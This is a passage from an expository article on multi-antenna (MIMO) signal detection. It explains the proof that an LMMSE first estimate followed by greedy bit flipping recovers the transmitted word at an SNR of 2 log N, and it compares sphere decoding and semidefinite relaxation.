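where the supremum runs over every transmitted word x* in {−1, +1}^N and every ρ ≥ 2 log N. It also states that the detector's worst-case cost is O(N³) operations, with each addition, multiplication, division or comparison of exact real numbers counted as one operation.

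P(x̂ ≠ x*) is the probability, over the random channel and noise, that at least one bit of the returned word is wrong. The supremum is the smallest number that this probability never exceeds for any transmitted word and any SNR of at least 2 log N. By the theorem, this number tends to zero. So for any tolerance, say 1%, there is a single size beyond which the detector fails with probability below 1% for every such word and SNR.

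This uniformity means that no small set of words stays hard to detect as N grows. The sign symmetry that makes all words equally hard for ML detection also applies to this detector. Flipping the signs of a transmitted bit and its column of H flips the sign of the matching entry of b and leaves the gains unchanged, so the detector has the same failure probability for every word. The SNR needs a separate argument because changing ρ changes both the received signal and the regularising term.

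The supremum is outside the probability, so the theorem does not guarantee that the detector works for all words on a single draw of the channel and noise. Suppose N = 64 and the failure probability is 1% for each word. On a typical draw, the detector could then fail for a great many words, since the average is about 1.8×10^17 out of 1.8×10^19. But the transmitter sends only one word, and the chance that the detector fails on that word is 1%.

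## Why the linear first guess is nearly right

At an SNR of 2 log N, the rounded LMMSE estimate usually still contains many wrong bits, but the fraction of bits that are wrong shrinks as N grows, which is all the search requires of its starting point. Papailiopoulos proves that, for every transmitted word and every SNR ρ ≥ 2 log N, the number of wrong bits is at most N/(log N)^(1/4), rounded up, with probability tending to one.

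### From wrong bits to squared error

The proof bounds the total squared error of the estimate b before rounding, which is easier to handle than the individual signs. A true bit is +1 or −1, so an entry of b with the wrong sign is at least 1 away from it and adds at least 1 to the squared error. Therefore

number of wrong bits ≤ ‖b − x*‖².

In the earlier two-antenna example, b was (1.33, −0.17) and the true word was (+1, +1). The squared error is 0.11 + 1.36 = 1.47, and one bit is wrong.

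The inequality is loose because correctly rounded bits also add to the squared error. For example, an estimate of 0.3 for a bit that is +1 rounds correctly but still adds 0.49.

### The squared error as a trace

Define the matrix

B = (I + (ρ/N)HᵀH)⁻¹.

Substituting the channel model into the LMMSE formula gives

b − x* = −Bx* + √(ρ/N)·BHᵀw.

The term −Bx* is the distortion that the regularising term causes, and the other term is the noise that remains in the estimate. Now hold the channel fixed and average the squared length over the noise. The cross term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. The noise term has covariance matrix (ρ/N)BHᵀHB, which equals B − B² because (ρ/N)HᵀH = B⁻¹ − I. The average squared error for this channel is therefore

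x*ᵀB²x* + tr(B) − tr(B²),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Only x*ᵀB²x* depends on the transmitted word. On a particular channel it can be large, if the word happens to point in a direction that the channel transmits weakly. Averaging over channels removes this dependence, because a Gaussian channel has no preferred direction. If O is any fixed rotation, HO has the same distribution as H, so the average of B² must treat all directions alike. The only symmetric matrices that do so are multiples of the identity, and the multiple here is the average of tr(B²) divided by N. Since x* has squared length N, the average of x*ᵀB²x* equals the average of tr(B²), and the two cancel. What remains is an exact identity for every N, ρ and word:

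E‖b − x*‖² = E tr(B).

The trace is also the sum of 1/(1 + ρλ) over the N eigenvalues λ of HᵀH/N. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the channel transmits one direction of the N-dimensional space that contains the words. At ρ = 13.9, the value of 2 log N for N = 1,024, a direction with λ = 1 contributes 0.07 to the squared error and a direction with λ = 0.01 contributes 0.88. The trace therefore roughly counts the directions that the receiver measures badly. A stronger signal lowers every term, so bounding the trace at ρ = 2 log N is enough.

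### Removing one row

Each row of H belongs to one receive antenna, and HᵀH is a sum of N pieces, one per row. Write r for row i, and let B₋ᵢ be the matrix B computed without that row. Define

qᵢ = (2 log N/N)·r B₋ᵢ rᵀ.

The receiver never computes qᵢ, which serves only in the proof. The standard formula for the inverse of a matrix after adding one such piece (the Sherman–Morrison formula) gives

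(2 log N/N)·r B rᵀ = qᵢ/(1 + qᵢ).

Taking the trace of B⁻¹B = I shows that tr(B) and these N quantities add up to N. Rearranging gives another exact identity:

tr(B) = Σ 1/(1 + qᵢ), summed over i from 1 to N.

The reason for removing the row is independence. B already contains row i and is smaller in that row's direction, because antenna i has measured it. B₋ᵢ depends only on the other rows, so r is a fresh Gaussian vector relative to it. The quantity r B₋ᵢ rᵀ then has mean tr(B₋ᵢ) and is usually close to it when N is large. Removing one row also raises the trace by at most 1. Together these facts suggest that every qᵢ is close to (2 log N/N)·tr(B), and the identity becomes an equation for the trace alone:

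tr(B) ≈ N/(1 + (2 log N/N)·tr(B)).

The trace can't be close to N, because the denominator would then be about 1 + 2 log N and the right-hand side would be far too small. It can't be close to zero either, because the right-hand side would then be close to N. The two sides balance when tr(B) is about N/√(2 log N). At N = 1,024, solving the equation exactly gives a trace of about 241, or an average squared error of 0.23 per bit.

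### Making the estimate rigorous

The proof needs only an upper limit on the trace. Since 1/(1 + q) falls as q rises, it is enough to show that q is rarely small. Papailiopoulos therefore replaces both approximations with one-sided bounds.

Let T be the expected trace at ρ = 2 log N. All rows have the same distribution, so averaging the identity gives T/N = E[1/(1 + q₁)]. Two estimates keep q₁ large:

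- The trace of B₋₁ is at least T/2, except with probability at most e^(−T²/(8N)). Its mean is at least T, because removing a row can only raise the trace, and replacing any one of the remaining rows changes it by at most 2. McDiarmid's inequality limits how often a quantity built from many independent inputs of small influence falls far below its mean.
- When that trace is at least T/2, r B₋₁ rᵀ is at least half the trace, except with probability at most e^(−T/32). This follows from a standard bound on the lower tail of Gaussian quadratic forms.

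If neither exception occurs, q₁ is at least (2 log N/N)·T/4. Otherwise 1/(1 + q₁) is still at most 1. Combining the cases gives

T/N ≤ 1/(1 + T·log N/(2N)) + e^(−T²/(8N)) + e^(−T/32).

The exponential terms could matter only if T were small. If T is at most 4√(N log N), however, it already lies below the desired bound for large N. If T is larger than that, each exponential is at most 1/N² for large N, and the inequality implies T² ≤ 2N²/log N + 2. In both cases, for all sufficiently large N,

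T ≤ 2N/√(log N).

This is about 2.8 times the heuristic value N/√(2 log N), but it has the right order of growth.

Markov's inequality turns this average into a statement about probability. A quantity that is never negative exceeds a level t with probability at most its mean divided by t. With t = N/(log N)^(1/4),

P(more than N/(log N)^(1/4) wrong bits) ≤ 2/(log N)^(1/4).

The right-hand side tends to zero very slowly, dropping below 1 only when N exceeds about 9 million. This does not affect the asymptotic result, because the proof adds this failure probability once and does not multiply it by the number of flips. The exponent 1/4 is a convenient choice, and the same argument works for any bound that grows faster than N/√(log N).

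### The Marchenko–Pastur prediction

Random-matrix theory gives a sharper value when ρ stays fixed as N grows. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the eigenvalues of HᵀH/N for a large square Gaussian matrix spread over the interval from 0 to 4 with density (1/2π)·√((4 − x)/x). Averaging 1/(1 + ρx) over this density gives the limiting squared error per bit,

m = (√(1 + 4ρ) − 1)/(2ρ).

This is also the positive solution of m = 1/(1 + ρm), the equation from the leave-one-row heuristic with a general ρ in place of 2 log N. For large ρ, it is close to 1/√ρ. The square root appears because many eigenvalues are near zero. The fraction below a small number ε is about 0.64·√ε, so the fraction below 1/ρ, where the receiver measures badly, is about 0.64/√ρ.

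At ρ = 2 log N, the formula gives 0.29 per bit for N = 64 and 0.23 for N = 1,024. It does not prove the bound that the theorem needs, because ρ grows with N. As ρ grows, the average of 1/(1 + ρx) depends increasingly on eigenvalues very close to zero, and the Marchenko–Pastur law alone does not control how quickly that part of the spectrum converges. Papailiopoulos credits the mathematician Boaz Nadler with pointing out the sharper prediction and this obstacle.

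### How many bits the first step gets wrong

To estimate the number of wrong bits rather than bound it, we need the distribution of the errors in b. In a large system, the interference left in a linear detector's output is close to Gaussian, as Guo explains in *Randomly Spread CDMA*. Each bit then behaves as if the transmitter had sent it alone over a noisier channel, and a single output SNR determines how often its sign is wrong.

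Alrashdi, Kammoun and colleagues (2020), in *Optimum M-PAM Transmission for Massive MIMO Systems with Channel Uncertainty*, proved a formula for the limiting error rate when the SNR and the ratio of receive to transmit antennas are fixed. For ±1 signals, a square system and a known channel, it reduces to

fraction of wrong bits ≈ Q(√s), where s = 1/(m + 1/ρ).

The equation for m simplifies the output SNR s to ρm. A lone bit would have an SNR of ρ, so m is also the fraction of the SNR that remains after interference. At N = 1,024 and ρ = 2 log N, m is only 23%.

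The following figures come from inserting ρ = 2 log N into a formula that Alrashdi and colleagues proved for fixed ρ, so they are not themselves proven.

| N | ρ = 2 log N | Squared error per bit, m | Output SNR, ρm | Wrong bits | Expected number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8.3 | 0.29 | 2.4 | 6.0% | 4 |
| 1,024 | 13.9 | 0.23 | 3.3 | 3.6% | 36 |
| 1,000,000 | 27.6 | 0.17 | 4.8 | 1.4% | 14,000 |

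The squared error at N = 1,024 is about 241, nearly seven times the estimated number of wrong bits. Most of the error therefore comes from bits that round correctly.

System size affects the table only through ρ. At a fixed SNR, the formula predicts the same error rate for every large N. Grimaldi, Duffee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated a related system with ±1 signals over complex-valued channels (*Physics-Inspired Probabilistic Computing for Extremely Large-Scale MIMO Detection*, 2026). The LMMSE error rate stayed about the same from 32×32 to 2048×2048 antennas.

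The estimate for N = 64 is the least certain, because the output SNR varies with the channel. Kammoun, Kharouf and colleagues (2008) note in *BER and Outage Probability Approximations for LMMSE Detectors on Correlated MIMO Channels* that the output SNR is approximately Gaussian in large systems, but that this approximation predicts bit-error rates poorly, especially in small systems. At N = 64 the output SNR typically varies by about a quarter of its mean. Allowing for this variation raises the estimate only from 3.8 wrong bits to about 4.1.

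Alrashdi and colleagues showed that the LMMSE amount of regularisation minimises both the squared error and the limiting fraction of wrong bits, so a different amount would not help. Using no regularisation gives the zero-forcing estimate, which does little better than guessing in a square system.

### The power that rounding alone would need

More signal power would eventually make the rounded LMMSE estimate correct in every bit. The calculation resembles the one for the ML threshold. The expected number of wrong bits, N·Q(√s), has to fall to about 1, which requires an output SNR of about 2 log N. For large ρ the output SNR is only about √ρ, so

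√ρ ≈ 2 log N, or ρ ≈ 4(log N)².

This is again a heuristic. It implies that rounding alone needs about 2 log N times as much power as ML detection. At N = 64, the required SNR is about 69 (18.4 dB) for rounding and 8.3 (9.2 dB) for ML detection. At N = 1,024, it is about 192 (22.8 dB) for rounding and 13.9 (11.4 dB) for ML detection. The true requirement for rounding is probably higher in small systems, because variation in the output SNR matters more when errors are rare.

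The same reasoning gives the correct threshold for the box relaxation. Thrampoulidis, Xu and Hassibi (2017), in *Symbol Error Rate Performance of Box-relaxation Decoders in Massive MIMO*, found that its error rate in a square system approaches Q(√(ρ/2)) at high SNR. Setting ρ/2 = 2 log N gives ρ = 4 log N, the threshold that Hu and Lu proved. Hu and Lu needed a separate argument because results at fixed SNR cannot distinguish a word with no errors from one whose number of errors grows more slowly than N.

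Flipping bits after rounding changes how the error rate depends on system size. Silva and colleagues increased the number of antennas on each side from 1 to 256 at a fixed SNR of 15 dB. As the system grew, the error rates of the linear detectors alone rose and then levelled off, but with bit flipping added they fell.

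## Why flipping one bit at a time reaches the right answer

After the first step, a small fraction of the bits are still wrong, and the search must correct them all without stopping at a wrong word.

### A path that depends on the noise

The main difficulty is that the path of the search depends on the same channel and noise as the cost. For a word picked in advance, standard estimates for Gaussian variables limit the chance that its cost is misleadingly low or that no single-bit flip lowers it. But the search moves at each step to the neighbour of lowest cost, which favours words whose cost the noise happens to lower.

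Selection of this kind can change probabilities greatly. A standard Gaussian variable exceeds 3 with probability 0.13%, but the largest of 1,024 independent ones exceeds 3 with probability 75%. We can therefore infer little about the words on the path from a bound for one fixed word, and Papailiopoulos points out that the 2008 analysis by Mohammed and colleagues has no bound that covers them.

He solves this by proving that, with probability tending to one over the channel and noise, every word near the true one satisfies the necessary inequalities simultaneously. The inequalities therefore hold whichever path the search takes.

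The proof probably could not do this for all 2^N words, because large channels seem to have traps, which are wrong words whose neighbours all have a higher cost. *Optimized Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Signal Detection in MIMO Systems* exhaustively searched 100 simulated random channels for traps at each of several small sizes. As N grew, the share of channels with a trap approached 100%, and the average number of traps rose rapidly. Even for N = 2 without noise, the exact probability of a trap is 14.6%. The paper also constructs special channels with at least 2^(N/2) − 1 traps, but it only conjectures that large Gaussian channels almost always have a trap.

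The proof therefore deals only with the controlled ball, which contains every word with at most 4N/(log N)^(1/4) wrong bits, rounded up. This is four times as many as the first step leaves. The ball shrinks relative to N, but so slowly that it contains every word until N exceeds about 10^111, so at the sizes in the simulations it would include the traps. The simulations don't contradict the proof, because the proof concerns the limit of large N.

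### The cost of being wrong, and the gain from putting it right

Take a word x whose error set S contains k positions. As before, h_i is column i of H times the sign of the transmitted bit. Write h_S for the sum of the h_i over all positions in S. Each wrong bit adds 2√(ρ/N)·h_i to the residual, which at the true word is just the noise w. At x, the residual is therefore

w + 2√(ρ/N)·h_S.

Expanding its squared length and subtracting ‖w‖², the cost of the true word, gives the excess cost of x:

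f(x) − f(x*) = 4[(ρ/N)‖h_S‖² + √(ρ/N)·w·h_S].

When k = 1, this is the earlier formula for a neighbour of the true word. The first term, the penalty for the wrong bits, is about 4ρk because ‖h_S‖² is close to Nk. The second term comes from the noise and is typically about 4√(ρk) in size.

A positive excess cost is not enough for the search, which also needs a flip that lowers the cost. Correcting the wrong bit i removes 2√(ρ/N)·h_i from the residual, so its gain is

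Δᵢ = 4[(ρ/N)(2h_i·h_S − ‖h_i‖²) + √(ρ/N)·w·h_i].

The product h_i·h_S involves all the other wrong bits, which makes the individual gains awkward to control. Papailiopoulos avoids this by adding them up. Summed over S, the products h_i·h_S give ‖h_S‖², and the total gain from the wrong bits is

Σ Δᵢ = 4[(ρ/N)(2‖h_S‖² − Σ‖h_i‖²) + √(ρ/N)·w·h_S],

where both sums run over S. This total is not the gain from correcting all k bits together. It adds up what each correction would achieve on its own.

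If the gains of the k wrong bits sum to at least ak, at least one of those bits has a gain of at least a, because the largest of k numbers is at least their average. The detector flips the bit with the largest gain among all N bits, so its next flip also lowers the cost by at least a, though it may well flip a different bit.

The earlier example with H = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] provides a check. The transmitter sent (+1, +1), the noise was (1, −2.5), and √(ρ/N) was 1. At the word (−1, −1), both bits are wrong and h_S is (3, 2), with squared length 13. The two columns have squared lengths 5 and 2, and w·h_S is −2. The formulas give

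excess cost = 4 × (13 − 2) = 44

summed gains = 4 × (26 − 7 − 2) = 68.

The costs in the table give the same value, 51.25 − 7.25 = 44. Correcting the first bit gains 42 and correcting the second gains 26, for a total of 68 and an average of 34. The larger gain, 42, is above that average.

The same formula explains why the search got stuck in the other example with this channel, where the transmitter sent (−1, +1) and the search started from (+1, −1). The signed columns there are (−2, −1) and (1, 1), with squared lengths 5 and 2. They nearly cancel, so their sum, (−1, 0), has squared length 1. With w·h_S = −0.8, the summed gains are 4 × (2 − 7 − 0.8) = −23.2. Correcting either bit alone raises the cost, by 10 for one and 13.2 for the other.

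Subtracting the first identity from the second shows what a trap requires in general:

summed gains − excess cost = (4ρ/N)(‖h_S‖² − Σ‖h_i‖²).

The right-hand side is zero when the columns of the wrong bits are perpendicular, and relatively small when they are nearly perpendicular. The summed gains and the excess cost are then almost equal. A trap can exist only if the summed gains are zero or less, so the noise has to be about as unfavourable to create a trap as to make the wrong word fit better than the true one. A search that changes one bit at a time can therefore work at the same first-order SNR as ML detection.

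### How many error sets there are

Both identities depend on the length of h_S, the lengths of the individual columns, and the product w·h_S. The proof uses a union bound to control these quantities for every error set in the ball. It multiplies the number of sets of each size by the chance that a given set of that size violates the required bound.

This leaves hardly any margin near the true word. At ρ = 2 log N, the chance that the noise cancels the penalty for a given set of k wrong bits is roughly e^(−k log N). The exponent's size is log N per wrong bit, or 13.8 for N = 1,000,000. The logarithm of the number of such sets, also per wrong bit, falls as k rises. For the same N, it is 13.8 at k = 1, 8.9 at k = 380 and 3.3 at k = 100,000. It therefore falls from the full size of the exponent to less than a quarter of it.

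Papailiopoulos therefore splits the ball at N/(log N)³ wrong bits, which is about 380 for N = 1,000,000. Loose estimates are enough in the outer region, above that number, but estimates in the inner region have to be almost exact.

### The outer region

For a fixed set S, each entry of h_S is a Gaussian number with variance k, so ‖h_S‖²/k is the sum of N squared standard Gaussians. A sum of this kind differs from N by more than 25% with probability at most 2e^(−N/128). The logarithm of the number of error sets in the whole ball is of order N·log log N/(log N)^(1/4), which is eventually much smaller than N/128. So, with probability tending to one, every set in the ball satisfies

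0.75Nk ≤ ‖h_S‖² ≤ 1.25Nk.

Sets with a single element are included, so no column has a squared length above 1.25N.

With the constants in the proof, this union bound drops below 1 only when N has more than a hundred trillion digits, so it gives no information about how well the detector performs at practical sizes.

For the noise, hold a channel that satisfies these inequalities fixed. Then √(ρ/N)·w·h_S is a Gaussian number with mean zero and variance at most 1.25ρk, and its size exceeds ρk/8 with probability at most

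2e^(−ρk/160), which is 2e^(−k log N/80) at ρ = 2 log N.

This exponent is only (log N)/80 per wrong bit, far less than the full Gaussian tail would give, because the proof allows so little noise. That is still enough because the number of sets is limited. There are at most (eN/k)^k sets of size k, which is at most e^(k(1 + 3 log log N)) because k is above N/(log N)³. For large N, 3 log log N is much smaller than (log N)/80, so the product of the two bounds is tiny for each k, and its sum over all k in the region tends to zero.

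The calculation at an SNR of 2 log N also covers every higher SNR. Dividing the inequality |√(ρ/N)·w·h_S| ≤ ρk/8 by √ρ removes ρ from the left side and leaves √ρ·k/8 on the right, which grows with ρ. So if the inequality holds at ρ = 2 log N for some channel and noise, it also holds for them at any larger ρ.

The worst allowed values now go into the identities. The excess cost is at least 4ρk × (0.75 − 0.125) and at most 4ρk × (1.25 + 0.125), so

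2.5ρk ≤ f(x) − f(x*) ≤ 5.5ρk.

The summed gains are at least 4ρk × (2 × 0.75 − 1.25 − 0.125) = 0.5ρk, so by the averaging step, some wrong bit has a gain of at least ρ/2. This is an eighth of the 4ρ a wrong bit would typically have, but it is more than enough for the search.

### The inner region, where the constant 2 matters

When few bits are wrong, the limit of ρk/8 on the noise is too strict, because the noise will exceed it for some of the many small error sets. The proof has to allow noise almost large enough to cancel the whole penalty, and show that the noise does not exceed this higher limit for any set.

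The noise cancels the penalty when w·h_S falls to about −√(ρN)·k. As before, this happens for a given set with probability about Q(√(ρk)). Now write ρ = c log N. The Gaussian tail becomes approximately

N^(−ck/2)/√(2πck log N).

There are about N^k/k! error sets of size k, since k positions can be picked one after another in about N^k ways and each set arises in k! different orders. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of dangerous sets of size k:

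N^(k(1 − c/2)) / (k!·√(2πck log N)).

At c = 2, the Gaussian tail contributes a factor of N^(−k) and the number of sets contributes N^k, so the powers of N cancel. This leaves 1/(k!·√(4πk log N)), which also appeared in the estimate of the ML threshold. Each term tends to zero as N grows because of the square root, and the sum over all k does too because of the factorial.

If c is above 2, a negative power of N remains and the expected number falls quickly. If c is below 2, the power is positive and the expected number grows without limit, starting with the sets of one wrong bit. The table gives the expected number of these one-bit sets, N·Q(√(c log N)), for three values of c.

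| N | c = 1.5 | c = 2 | c = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 2.7 | 0.07 | 0.002 |
| 10^12 | 61 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| 10^24 | 43,000 | 0.04 | 0.00000003 |

The growth for c below 2 is not a weakness of the union bound, since no detector can succeed at those SNRs.

Proving this estimate at c = 2 requires care because the cancellation is exact, so even a constant-factor error would break it. If the only available bound were ‖h_S‖² ≤ 1.25Nk, as in the outer region, the noise variance could be 25% larger than assumed. The tail would then weaken from N^(−k) to about N^(−0.8k), and the union bound would grow like N^(0.2k).

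Papailiopoulos therefore uses a relative error that shrinks as N grows,

δ = 1/(log N)^(5/4),

and shows that ‖h_S‖² lies between (1 − δ)Nk and (1 + δ)Nk for every set in the inner region. A given set violates this with probability at most 2·exp(−N/(8(log N)^(5/2))). The logarithm of the number of inner sets is of order N·log log N/(log N)³, which is smaller for large N because 3 is greater than 5/2. This comparison is the reason for splitting the ball at N/(log N)³. Any fixed power above 5/2 would serve equally well. With the split at the third power, the exponent 5/4 in δ could likewise be any number from 1 up to, but not including, 3/2.

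Next comes the noise. The proof requires

|w·h_S| ≤ (1 − 4δ)·√(ρN)·k,

which is just short of full cancellation. Again it is enough to prove this at ρ = 2 log N, since the right-hand side grows with ρ. Allowing for the slightly larger variance, a given set violates the limit with probability at most

(2/√(k log N))·N^(−k(1 − 9δ)).

The 9δ consists of 8δ from the margin and δ from the error in the variance. The margin of 4δ counts twice because the exponent depends on the square of the limit. Multiplying by N^k/k! cancels the main powers of N and leaves a factor N^(9δk), which equals e^(9k/(log N)^(1/4)). For sufficiently large N, this factor is at most 2^k, which grows more slowly than k!. The sum over k is then at most about 9.4/√(log N), which tends to zero.

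With these bounds, the excess cost in the inner region satisfies

12δρk ≤ f(x) − f(x*) ≤ 8ρk,

and the summed gains are at least

4ρk × [2(1 − δ) − (1 + δ) − (1 − 4δ)] = 4δρk.

Some wrong bit therefore has a gain of at least 4δρ, or 4ρ/(log N)^(5/4). At ρ = 2 log N this is 8/(log N)^(1/4), which shrinks towards zero far more slowly than 1/N, the smallest gain the detector accepts.

Guarantees for local search often don't give an exact constant. *Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression. Algorithmic Barriers and a Local Search Algorithm* (2017) proves that a local search can find the positions of a sparse vector's nonzero entries from noisy Gaussian measurements, if the number of measurements exceeds a certain level by a large enough constant factor. The theorem doesn't specify that factor. A similar result for MIMO detection would have shown recovery at some unspecified multiple of log N,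 which would have left open whether fast detectors need more power than exhaustive search.

### Why the search stays in the ball

With probability tending to one, the first step leaves at most N/(log N)^(1/4) wrong bits, rounded up, and all the inequalities above hold. This follows from the union bound, which does not require independence, so the starting word can depend on the same channel and noise as the costs. The rest of the argument involves no probability and applies to any channel and noise that meet these conditions.

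Every flip lowers the cost, but flipping a correct bit adds an error. In a small noiseless example, N = 3 and ρ = 3, so √(ρ/N) = 1. The columns of H are (3, 2, 0), (1, −4, 1) and (−2, 0, 0), the transmitted word is (+1, +1, +1), and the search starts with the first two bits wrong.

| Word | Wrong bits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, +1) | 2 | 84 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | 3 | 36 |
| (−1, +1, −1) | 2 | 20 |
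| (+1, +1, −1) | 1 | 16 |
| (+1, +1, +1) | 0 | 0 |

At the start, correcting the first bit would lower the cost to 72, and correcting the second would lower it to 52. Flipping the third bit, which is already correct, would lower it to 36, so the detector flips that one, leaving all three bits wrong. It then corrects the second, first and third bits in turn. This takes two more flips than correcting only the first two bits would.

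In a large system, a run of such flips might conceivably carry the search out of the controlled ball, where the proof has nothing to say. The costs rule this out. Write R for N/(log N)^(1/4). The starting word has at most R wrong bits, apart from rounding. Its excess cost is at most 8ρ per wrong bit, whichever region it lies in, and so at most

8ρR.

Every word at the edge of the ball has at least 4R wrong bits and lies in the outer region, where the excess cost is at least 2.5ρ per wrong bit. Its excess cost is therefore at least

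2.5ρ × 4R = 10ρR.

Each flip changes the number of wrong bits by exactly one, so the search cannot leave the region bounded by the edge words without landing on one of them. It never does, because every edge word has a higher objective value than the starting word, and the objective value never rises along the path. Rounding up the number of wrong bits at the start adds at most 8ρ to the bound of 8ρR, and 8ρ is less than the difference of 2ρR when R exceeds 4.

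This barrier requires the ball to be larger than the region where the search starts. With a radius of 3R, the guaranteed excess cost at the edge would be only 7.5ρR, which is below the bound on the excess cost at the start. Any radius above 3.2R would work.

### Why it stops only at the true word, and how soon

At every wrong word in the ball, some flip has a gain of at least 4ρ/(log N)^(5/4), since for large N this is smaller than the ρ/2 available in the outer region. This bound is also larger than 1/N, so the detector's first stopping rule cannot apply at any wrong word in the ball.

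The detector stops at the true word because flipping any one bit would raise the cost by at least 12ρ/(log N)^(5/4). When only one bit is wrong, the true word is among the neighbours and has the lowest cost of any word in the ball, so the detector corrects that bit.

To bound the number of flips, divide the excess cost at the start by the least that each flip takes off it. If the search has made T flips without reaching the true word, its excess cost is still positive, so

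T × 4ρ/(log N)^(5/4) < 8ρN/(log N)^(1/4), and therefore T < 2N log N.

To allow for rounding, Papailiopoulos uses the safer bound of 4N log N, which holds for all sufficiently large N. The SNR cancels, so a stronger signal does not change the bound. The detector's limit of 4N⌈log₂N⌉ flips is always higher, because log₂N is about 1.44 times the natural logarithm. The second stopping rule therefore doesn't end the search before it reaches the true word.

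The bound is pessimistic because it assumes the highest possible starting objective and the smallest possible decrease at every flip. For a typical set of k wrong bits, the objective starts about 4ρk too high and correcting one bit lowers it by about 4ρ, which suggests about k flips. At N = 1,024 and ρ = 2 log N, the first step leaves roughly 36 wrong bits, so this estimate gives about 36 flips, while the bound of 4N log N is about 28,400.

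## Sphere decoding and other earlier detectors

Before the new theorem, there were slow detectors that always return the maximum-likelihood word and fast ones that usually come close to it. Nobody had proved that a fast detector recovers the whole word at an SNR of 2 log N. The closest result, for the box relaxation, required twice the signal power.

### Searching a tree of partial words

Sphere decoding returns the same word as exhaustive search but skips most of the candidates. It starts by triangularising the channel. Any square matrix H is a product QR, where Q only rotates or reflects vectors and R has nothing but zeros below its diagonal. Rotation preserves length, so with a = √(ρ/N) the cost becomes

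f(x) = ‖Qᵀy − aRx‖².

Only the last entry in the last row of R can be nonzero, so the last square in this sum depends on bit N alone. The square before it depends on bits N − 1 and N, and so on up to the first, which depends on every bit. The decoder can therefore fix the bits from last to first and add up the squares as it goes. Its choices form a tree in which every partial word has two continuations.

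The running total never decreases, because each step adds a square. The decoder sets a radius r in advance, and when the total for a partial word exceeds r², it discards that word and everything below it in the tree. If any complete words remain, the one with the smallest total is the ML word, since every discarded word has a total above r². If none remain, the decoder enlarges the radius and starts again.

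For the earlier channel H = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] with received signal (4, −0.5) and a = 1, R is [[2.24, 1.34], [0, 0.45]] and Qᵀy is (3.35, −2.24). The second bit contributes 7.2 to the squared distance if it is +1 and 3.2 if it is −1. When the second bit is +1, the first bit adds 0.05 if it is +1 and 18.05 if it is −1. When the second bit is −1, those amounts are 6.05 and 48.05. With r² = 8, both values of the second bit are within the limit, but the only complete word within it is (+1, +1), at 7.25. With r² = 5, the decoder discards +1 for the second bit, finds that both words with −1 exceed the limit, and has to start again.

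The true second bit is +1, but −1 looked better at first because the last diagonal entry of R is only 0.45, which makes the signals for the two values of that bit similar. Large channels have the same problem near the top of the tree. After k decisions the decoder has used only k of the N received numbers, so even a bad partial word has accumulated little squared distance.

### Cubic in practice, exponential in the limit

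Hassibi and Vikalo (2005), in *On the sphere-decoding algorithm I. Expected complexity*, derived a closed formula for the sphere decoder's average complexity over the channel and noise. They had first presented this analysis in 2001. In the companion paper, *On the sphere-decoding algorithm II*, they evaluated the formula for multi-antenna systems. The average complexity appeared polynomial over a wide range of SNRs and antenna numbers, and was often roughly cubic. They concluded that receivers could run ML detection in real time.

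In *An exponential lower bound on the expected complexity of sphere decoding* (2004), Jaldén and Ottersten called the belief that sphere decoding has polynomial average cost a "misconception", though they agreed that the decoder is competitive for problems of moderate size. In their 2005 journal article, they proved that the average cost grows exponentially with N at any fixed SNR.

This is because the radius has to grow with N. The true word's squared distance from the received vector is ‖w‖², which averages N and typically varies by √(2N). A sphere of fixed radius would almost never contain the true word when N is large, so r² has to be close to N. Many decoders shrink the radius each time they find a closer complete word, but they can't shrink r² below the ML word's squared distance, which is also close to N when ML detection succeeds.

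A budget of N is far too generous for a partial word. The correct partial word costs only about k after k decisions. If j of the k decided bits are wrong, the cost is distributed as (1 + 4ρj/N) times a sum of k squared standard Gaussians. Half the bits of a random partial word are wrong on average, so the mean over all 2^k partial words is

k(1 + 2ρk/N), which is at most k(1 + 2ρ).

At depth k = N/(4ρ + 2) this is at most N/2. By Markov's inequality, at least half of all partial words at that depth, on average, still fit the budget of N. The same holds at every smaller depth. Adding up half of 2 + 4 + … + 2^k gives a lower bound on the average number of partial words the decoder visits:

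2^(N/(4ρ+2)) − 1.

Papailiopoulos gives Jaldén and Ottersten's bound in this form. The table lists its values at ρ = 2 log N. The last column comes from the same argument with the sharper mean k(1 + 2ρk/N).

| N | 2 log N | 2^(N/(4ρ+2)) − 1 | Sharper version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 511 |
| 1,024 | 13.9 | 2×10^5 | 10^36 |
| 10,000 | 18.4 | 10^40 | 10^312 |

At N = 64, the bound of 2.5 is uninformative, because any decoder must visit 64 partial words to complete one. At a fixed SNR of 20 dB, the exponent N/(4ρ + 2) rises by one only with every 402 additional bits, so exponential growth can go unnoticed at the sizes engineers simulate. Hassibi and Vikalo's average complexities are therefore consistent with Jaldén and Ottersten's limit.

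The lower bounds understate the work at moderate sizes. For N = 64 and ρ = 2 log N, summing the survival probabilities over every depth gives an average on the order of a million partial words. That is feasible, but at N = 1,024 the search is hopeless. When ρ grows as 2 log N, the exponent in Jaldén and Ottersten's bound is N/(8 log N + 2), so the work grows more slowly than at fixed SNR but still faster than any polynomial.

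### Semidefinite relaxation

A relaxation enlarges the set of candidates until the minimisation becomes easy, and then rounds the answer back to a word. Semidefinite relaxation begins by writing the cost in terms of products of bits. Let X be the matrix with entries Xᵢⱼ = xᵢxⱼ. Then

f(x) = ‖y‖² − 2a·yᵀHx + a²·Σ GᵢⱼXᵢⱼ,

where G = HᵀH and the sum runs over all i and j. This is linear in x and X, and the difficulty now lies in the requirement X = xxᵀ. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Tightness of a new and enhanced semidefinite relaxation for MIMO detection*, describe the conventional way to loosen it. The receiver requires only that X − xxᵀ have no negative eigenvalues. For ±1 bits it also keeps the diagonal entries of X equal to 1. The result is a convex problem, which standard methods solve to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

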